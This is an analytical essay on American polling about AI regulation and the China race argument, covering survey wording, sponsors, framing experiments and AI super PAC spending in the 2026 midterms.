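Some pollsters ask people to rate several goals separately, which avoids an artificial choice. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report.

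Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, worker protection and innovation, but Republicans rated competing with other countries higher than Democrats did. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the AP that China's progress was no reason for Americans to be less humane about AI.

When respondents rated each aim separately, they put competition with China well below human control. That makes it harder to argue that the large majorities for safety exist only because pollsters set up a false choice. But ratings can't show which aim people would choose if two conflicted, since respondents may call all of them very important.

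Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, and the polling firm GBAO found something similar among 1,000 registered voters in July 2026. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Proceed with Caution* that competition with China came last in a list of concerns that included online predators, scams and the cost of living. But the item described China overtaking the United States as the world's dominant economic power, so it didn't measure concern about AI specifically. A voter could rank that item below child safety and still want the US to have better AI than China.

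### Who paid for these polls

Several sponsors have as much interest in their results as TechNet has in its own. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI companies to respect copyright, commissioned a poll in which more people supported AI guardrails than said leading China in technology is important. Jones (2026) notes in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that AI threatens the livelihoods of the coalition's members. The finding compares support for two separate ideas, so it doesn't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

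The AI Policy Institute's more recent work has the same kind of problem as the industry's polls. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on June 10–11, 2026. It found that 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards and 8% chose no regulation. The standards were meant to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative made users responsible for any illegal activity. Few industry groups officially ask for that alternative.

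Support for oversight was lower when the other option was more realistic. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and supported federal national-security testing by 59% to 23%. The institute concedes on its website that the size of the majority depends on the question. In two questions that worded a ban on local data centres identically, the ban had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centres with safeguards.

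The institute also overstates its Republican results. It claims in a heading that "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" among Republicans, but its report puts their support for government-led safety standards at 61%. The mistake is much smaller than those in the Cicero Institute's briefing, but it shows the same habit of making a favourable result sound unanimous.

The largest majorities come from Gallup and Fox News, neither of which campaigns for stricter AI rules. If all the evidence came from groups that do, it would be reasonable to discount it heavily. Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file, and a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly directed the poll. AP-NORC used a panel recruited by probability sampling. The industry therefore has little reason to object to the samples, and the main doubts about the 80% figures concern the wording of the questions.

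### Voters want both

Most voters who choose safety rules also care about competition with China and American leadership. In Gallup's survey, 79% of adults said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would keep safety rules even if that meant slower development. At least 59% of adults must therefore hold both views (79 plus 80, minus 100). Third Way found that 76% agreed the country needs national standards that protect people from harm while maintaining US leadership in AI, although that statement didn't make respondents choose between the two.

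Restricting what China can obtain serves both safety and the US lead, and it is popular. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. In its 2026 poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. The questions were leading and the sponsor has a stake in the issue, but export controls would cost American companies that sell abroad, so supporting them isn't the same as supporting the industry's agenda.

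In March 2025, Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters about both aims. A majority supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Each position had majority support across party lines. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities, and that most choose safety when they can't have both.

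## Whether the China message changes voters' minds

RAND's survey and others found that many Americans worry about China leading in AI. The industry's campaign depends on a further claim, that hearing about China makes voters want lighter regulation. That would be a framing effect, in which people answer differently because of how an issue is presented. Polls on how worried people are can't show a framing effect, because a voter can worry about China without changing their mind about AI rules.

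To show that the China message changes voters' minds, a pollster would have to compare people who had just heard it with similar people who hadn't. Hardly anyone has done this for AI policy. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that asked the same people the same question twice.

### TechNet's before-and-after question

In TechNet's June 2025 survey of 2,065 voters, conducted by Morning Consult, 71.3% chose a single national policy over fifty state policies when first asked. After a series of arguments, 75.6% did, according to TechNet's published results. In TechNet's November survey of 1,978 voters, support rose from 70.7% to 74.8%.

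The rise is probably real, since the same people answered both times and it appeared in both surveys. But it was small in June, a net 88 people, or about 15% of the number who had first preferred state policies.

China may have had little to do with the change in voters' answers. Only two of the nine items between the first and second time the question was asked in June mentioned China. The other seven covered start-ups, jobs, compliance across state lines and whether state officials can spot security vulnerabilities, and any of these could have persuaded people.

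Voters had also answered questions about the race with China before they first chose a policy. If the China message works, those questions had probably already raised the 71%, so the later rise would understate the message's effect.

The survey also had no control group of randomly chosen voters who answered twice without hearing the arguments. The repeated question opened with the remark that "people change their mind over the course of a survey", which might have prompted some respondents to change their answers regardless of the arguments.

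In November, Morning Consult added a question about other countries moving faster than the United States before respondents first gave their view. Before asking for their view again, it added three statements about national security threats, competition with foreign nations and adversaries exploiting security gaps. Yet the first answer was about the same as in June, and so was the rise between the first and second answers (4.1 points against 4.3). If foreign rivalry were the most persuasive part of the case, these additions should have moved more people. This is weak evidence, because the surveys took place five months apart and the original two China items may have already persuaded everyone who was open to the argument.

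Even a perfect version of this test would show only that voters had become keener on national rules, which could be strict ones.

### A larger shift among older voters

The May 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project comes closer to the industry's claim. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates asked voters about limits on AI development before and after raising the prospect of a Chinese lead. At first, 66% preferred policies that put limits on AI and 19% preferred ones that let Americans develop it as quickly as possible.

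McLaughlin then asked respondents which risk was greater, and 43% said a Chinese lead. In the same survey, 74% said they didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. When McLaughlin repeated the original question, support for rapid development had risen by 14 points, but half the voters still wanted limits. The breakdown by group comes from America's New Majority Project's full results.

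| Group | Rapid development, first asking | Rapid development, second asking | Limits, first asking | Limits, second asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 19% | 33% | 66% | 50% |
| Republicans | 19% | 35% | 66% | 50% |
| Democrats | 24% | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% | 73% | 52% |
| Generation X | 16% | 36% | 65% | 46% |
| Millennials | 25% | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| Generation Z | 34% | 35% | 55% | 53% |

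Democrats' views shifted nearly as much as Republicans', which is surprising because Republicans say they care much more about American leadership. The shift differed much more by age. Support for rapid development more than doubled among people in Generation X and older but barely changed among Generation Z.

A shift of 14 points is large, and some of it probably came from the China message. But the survey had no control group, and respondents heard only one side. In a real campaign, opponents would argue that limits might not slow American companies much, or that China might face limits of its own. The poll is also more than two years old, and it measured opinion within minutes of the message. The 14 points are best read as roughly the most that a single one-sided message can shift opinion.

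America's New Majority Project, the sponsor, concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions", but that rapid development was still a minority position.

### How the message does against a reply

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed 1,000 registered voters on December 4–8, 2025, plus extra interviews with some groups. It tested two possible replies against the argument that the US should build more data centres to boost the economy, create good local jobs and stay competitive with countries like China.

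One reply was that the country should try to slow or stop data centre construction because it raises costs, drains local energy and enriches technology billionaires. It beat the argument by only a net 4 points. The other was that construction would continue but should come with protections for consumers and the environment, and that technology companies should pay their fair share. It beat the argument by 44 points (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*).

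China was one of three reasons in the argument, and Navigator didn't test a version without it, so we can't tell how much China contributed to the result. The result does suggest that the message is much more useful against people who want to stop AI projects than against people who want rules for them. Voters who liked the argument could choose the second reply and still get the data centres, the jobs and the competition with China.

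### Randomised experiments

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov. They gave randomly chosen groups different messages about the AI race with China, and described the survey in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019).

Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group of 510 people read nothing more. A second group also read that the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, with a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. A third group read that the race could cause catastrophic accidents, with a warning from Elon Musk about World War III. The last group also read that the race could cause catastrophic accidents, but with a quotation from Stephen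 Hawking about managing AI for the good of the world. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

| Message | Group size | Agreed with more military AI | Agreed with cooperating with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the arms race news | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| The race could cause a war | 493 | 46% | 50% |
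| AI should serve all humanity | 492 | 50% | 51% |

The message about staying ahead of China had no detectable effect, even on support for military AI, where an effect should have been most likely. Only the warning about war had a statistically significant effect, reducing support for military AI. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports this reduction as 27%, which can't mean percentage points, because agreement fell by about 3 points and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%.

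This experiment is better evidence than the repeated questions, but neither of its outcomes concerns rules for American AI companies. The control group also read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured only what an argument for staying ahead adds once people know there is a race. With around 500 people in each group, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be chance, so the experiment might have missed an effect as large as the rise in TechNet's surveys. It also dates from 2018, when few respondents had ever used a chatbot.

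There seems to be no published experiment that randomly varies a China message and then measures support for regulating AI at home. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* cites a related 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko, in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Framing can therefore change views on AI rules, at least in some groups, and a China message might reduce support for them.

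Another experiment tested whether people prefer AI regulation aimed at safety or innovation, without mentioning China. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents saw pairs of proposed regulations that varied at random in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies would enforce them, and whether they were national or international. Across all countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The preference in the United States was among the strongest of the seven countries.

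The preference for safety was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in workplaces and policing. Worries about foreign rivals presumably matter most in warfare, so this is weak evidence that such worries don't easily override a concern for safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all seven countries for that comparison, and nobody told respondents that a safer policy might mean losing to China.

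The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, mostly in six states, to test whether candidates' positions on AI would affect votes (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position. In all six states, candidates who supported limits on state AI laws lost more support than they gained. Republicans were fairly neutral about such limits nationally but more negative in the six states. The survey presented these positions without any argument about China, so the results show the opposition that the message would have to overcome.

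The same survey showed respondents an unattributed quotation from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, about doing everything possible to "help our companies win" and removing red tape. Thirty-five percent agreed with it and 21% disagreed. That is respectable support for a call to deregulate, especially when 71% of respondents saw AI as concerning or a big threat. Sixty percent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, though it proposed no policy that would require anyone to give something up.

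### What the election advertisements talked about

The AI super PACs could have put the China message to millions of voters in 2026, but the Texas Tribune (2026) found that most of their ads didn't explicitly mention AI. The Tribune connected this to polls showing that voters were sceptical of AI and didn't want data centres nearby.

The clearest use of the China message was in a Texas ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House. The ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior", and its only mention of technology was investment in Texas to "defeat China". American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, spent about $372,000 airing it. Gober won the nomination, but voters who liked the ad might have been responding to "MAGA" rather than the China message.

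Elsewhere the ads used themes that appealed to each party's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns, including one by Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate that praised Ben McAdams of Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". A June report carried by ArcaMax quotes an ad about President Trump's praise for Representative Celeste Maloy and another about Representative Val Hoyle standing up to "big pharma".

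Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ads mentioned China. If few did, as these examples suggest, the strategists presumably thought party loyalty and local jobs would win more votes. They may still have thought the China message was useful, since a super PAC's ads only need to win the seat. Build American AI ran the network's issue campaigns, but by May 2026 it too was promoting AI's economic benefits to voters, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. That month, Leading the Future released a poll on optimism about AI, in which 52% of 1,000 registered voters expected AI to have a positive effect and 36% a negative one.

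Candidates on both sides talked about China themselves. In Texas, American Mission supported Jessica Steinmann and Jace Yarbrough, who both promised to beat China in AI. Colin Allred, a Democrat supported by the rival Public First network, wanted to win the race with chip export controls while leaving state AI laws in place. The same network spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican who favoured American dominance over China and uniform national rules. A voter who cared about China could have chosen a candidate supported by either network.

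### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

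Lasher, like Bores, supported AI safety rules. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so the result wasn't clearly a win for Leading the Future. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent on the opposing side.

Both networks had earlier claimed that their ads were working. In March, Public First's poll put Bores in first place with 20%, while Leading the Future's put him at 11%, twelve points behind the leader. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that a poll for another candidate, George Conway, also put Bores at 11%. Leading the Future's figure was therefore probably closer to the truth at the time.

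After the vote, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks may have helped Bores, but $15 million of supportive ads would also make a little-known candidate more popular. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto didn't claim credit for the defeat and said the group would keep backing supporters of a national framework.

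This race is nearly useless as a test of the China message because its voters were Manhattan Democrats, who are among the Americans least likely to care about leading the world in AI.

### The general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. That may not fully explain the low spending, since a group that wants allies in both parties also has reason to stay out of the races that decide which one controls Congress.

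Leading the Future did well in Republican primaries, and all three candidates it backed in Texas and North Carolina in March won. But it often chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. Tom Sell, a Texas Republican, had already won 40% of the primary vote, more than double any rival's share, before American Mission spent about $579,000 on the runoff. Brian Roberts, a professor of government, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy was to "elect kindred spirits". Such wins can give the industry allies in Congress even if the spending doesn't change voters' minds.

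The losses in November are just as hard to interpret. The network's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who used the nickname "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to Stan, and those backed by Public First presumably did not lose because voters wanted stricter AI rules.

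Democrats won control of Congress that night, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly attributes the result to anger over data centres. Voters can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. In Utah, Representative Blake Moore stressed the importance of data centres to national security and called for local communities to have a say in managing water and other resources. He won a primary against a challenger who had tried to make a large data centre project a central issue. That race was about the closest the 2026 campaign came to testing the message, but Moore's incumbency may also have helped him win.

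The China message may matter more in Congress than among voters. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends heavily on elections, and may be afraid to anger it. Lawmakers who already want to help the industry can cite China as their public reason, whether or not it persuades voters.
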